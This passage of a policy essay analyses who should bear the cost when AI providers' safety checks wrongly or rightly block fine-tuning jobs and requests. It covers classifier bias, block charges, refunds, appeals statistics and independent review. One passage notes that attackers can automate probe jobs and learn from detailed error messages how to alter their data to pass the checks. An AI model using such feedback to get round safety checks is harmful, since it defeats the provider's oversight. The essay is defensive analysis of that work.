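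People who write about demographic groups may also trigger more false alarms. OpenAI found that its moderation model tended to label sentences hateful when they named such a group. Adding 69,000 artificial examples to the training data reduced the bias "to some degree". If the checks on fine-tuning jobs share this bias, they could wrongly block a charity that trains a model on accounts of discrimination.

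An average false positive rate does not show this concentration. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 honest jobs and wrongly blocks ten, a rate of 1%. Twenty of the 1,000 jobs train abuse classifiers, and eight of those are blocked. At $50 per block, the classifier developers pay an average of $20 per job and everyone else pays about 10 cents. An attacker whose jobs are blocked 56.2% of the time pays about $28. These numbers are invented, but if mistakes were this concentrated, a charge that costs honest customers an average of 50 cents per job would cost one legitimate group about 70% as much as it costs attackers.

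Each charge would hurt small developers more than large companies, even if they were blocked no more often. A $50 charge is ten times the price of one of thomas11's $5 jobs. A company that runs hundreds of jobs can budget for a few such charges, but a student with one project could lose a large part of the budget to a single one.

A provider could exempt customers after reviewing what they do. OpenAI already gives vetted security professionals more access for cybersecurity work. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, an OpenAI employee said that customers could get exemptions from the rule on faces only after a review of their use, and not just by paying more. Such reviews would help an established classifier company much more than a student whose emails go unanswered.

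### Who should pay for a mistake

The main argument for refunds is that the provider chooses the checks and can improve them. If it has to refund $400 whenever it wrongly blocks a finished model, it has a reason to make the checks more accurate. The provider also chooses how cautious to be. OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* says that the company's checks on generated text sometimes flag safe outputs as a side effect of reducing the risk of missing harmful ones. That caution may be sensible, but it is hard to justify charging customers whose models are wrongly blocked because of it.

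A charge for blocked jobs can make false alarms profitable. SpaceXSI's *Pricing*, updated in October 2026, includes a similar charge for ordinary requests to its Grok models. The customer pays $0.05 if the company's system finds a violation before the model answers, and still pays for the answer if the system finds one afterwards. With Grok 4.7, a 1,000-token request with a 500-token answer normally costs half a cent, so the company earns ten times as much by blocking the request as by answering it, and doesn't have to generate anything.

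If SpaceXSI's system wrongly refused 1% of such requests, the fee would raise an honest customer's bill by about 9%. There is no evidence that SpaceXSI sets its checks with this income in mind, or that the fee has reduced abuse. Microsoft doesn't add a fee for requests to models in its catalog, but when it blocks a prompt or an answer, it still charges for the safety check and the model's work. It is more generous with fine-tuning, where it doesn't charge for blocked jobs.

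The argument against refunds is that other customers pay for the probes. In the earlier example of 10,000 jobs a month, the checks block 60 malicious jobs. If each had finished $120 of training, refunds would total $7,200, or about 73 cents for every job that passes. That is a small subsidy, and it overstates the provider's own costs. But a single attacker who automated 1,000 more failed jobs could add about $12 to the price of every other job. Probes that the data check stops cost much less. A provider could limit refunded training runs per account, though cheap accounts would weaken the limit.

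Refunds also give the provider a financial reason to approve doubtful models. It loses $400 on each job it blocks, even when the block is correct, and would keep the money if it let the model through. A block charge gives it a financial reason to block doubtful models instead. To reward accuracy, the payment would have to depend on whether the block was correct, and someone would have to determine that.

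### Appeals and confirmed violations

Appeals are one way to find out, and other online services have used them on a very large scale. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers banned accounts, and TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* covers copyright claims against video uploaders. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives figures for platforms' internal appeals under the European Union's main law on online content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) comes from an independent body certified under that law to review social media companies' decisions.

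| Decision | How many people contested it | Share decided in their favor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's account bans, January–June 2026 | 398,000 appeals, against 11.4 million bans | 11% |
| YouTube copyright claims, 2024 | Fewer than 1% of 2.2 billion claims | Over 65% |
| Platforms' moderation decisions in the EU, to February 2026 | 165 million decisions | About 30% |
| Social media disputes taken to Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025–March 2026 | More than 24,000 disputes | 59% where it could review the content |

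These percentages show that reviewers often reverse the decisions people contest, and that most people don't contest them. They aren't false positive rates, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and YouTube uploaders typically won because the claimant dropped the claim or failed to answer in time. If customers had to appeal to recover a small block charge, many would probably do what thomas11 did with the $5 jobs, and the provider would keep the money.

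Reviewing each blocked job before charging for it would be fairer. Suppose a reviewer spends an hour on each of the 159 blocked jobs in the earlier example, at $100 an hour. The total is $15,900, or $1.59 for each of the 10,000 jobs submitted. If the reviewer judges nine in ten cases correctly, the provider charges for 54 malicious jobs instead of 60, and about 10 honest jobs instead of 99. Honest customers' share of the charges falls from 62% to about 15%, while the average charge per malicious job falls by only a tenth. But if only 10 of the 10,000 jobs were malicious, honest customers would still pay about 65% of the charges.

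A provider should charge for a blocked job only if a reviewer finds evidence of deliberate misuse, because customers can break its rules without intending harm. For example, an OpenAI employee said that cartoon characters count as people under the ban on images of people, so someone who trains a model on cartoons may break that rule innocently. The provider could still block the job and waive the charge.

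Reviews have drawbacks besides the time they take. The reviewer has to read training data that may be confidential, and Microsoft doesn't store that data as part of its safety evaluation, so the customer might have to supply it again. Attackers can appeal too, and they can learn from a detailed answer what to change. OpenAI's employee said the company had at first kept its error messages vague to prevent abuse, but also offered to tell wguo6358 which examples to look at. A provider could give that much detail only to customers whose identity it has checked.

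An outside reviewer would be most useful if the provider kept the money from block charges, because the provider would otherwise be ruling on charges that it profits from. Appeals Centre Europe, which covers social media, received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, so people do use such a body once it exists. No equivalent appears to exist for fine-tuning. A reviewer for fine-tuning could examine a random sample of blocked jobs, including those whose owners never appealed, and publish the share blocked by mistake.
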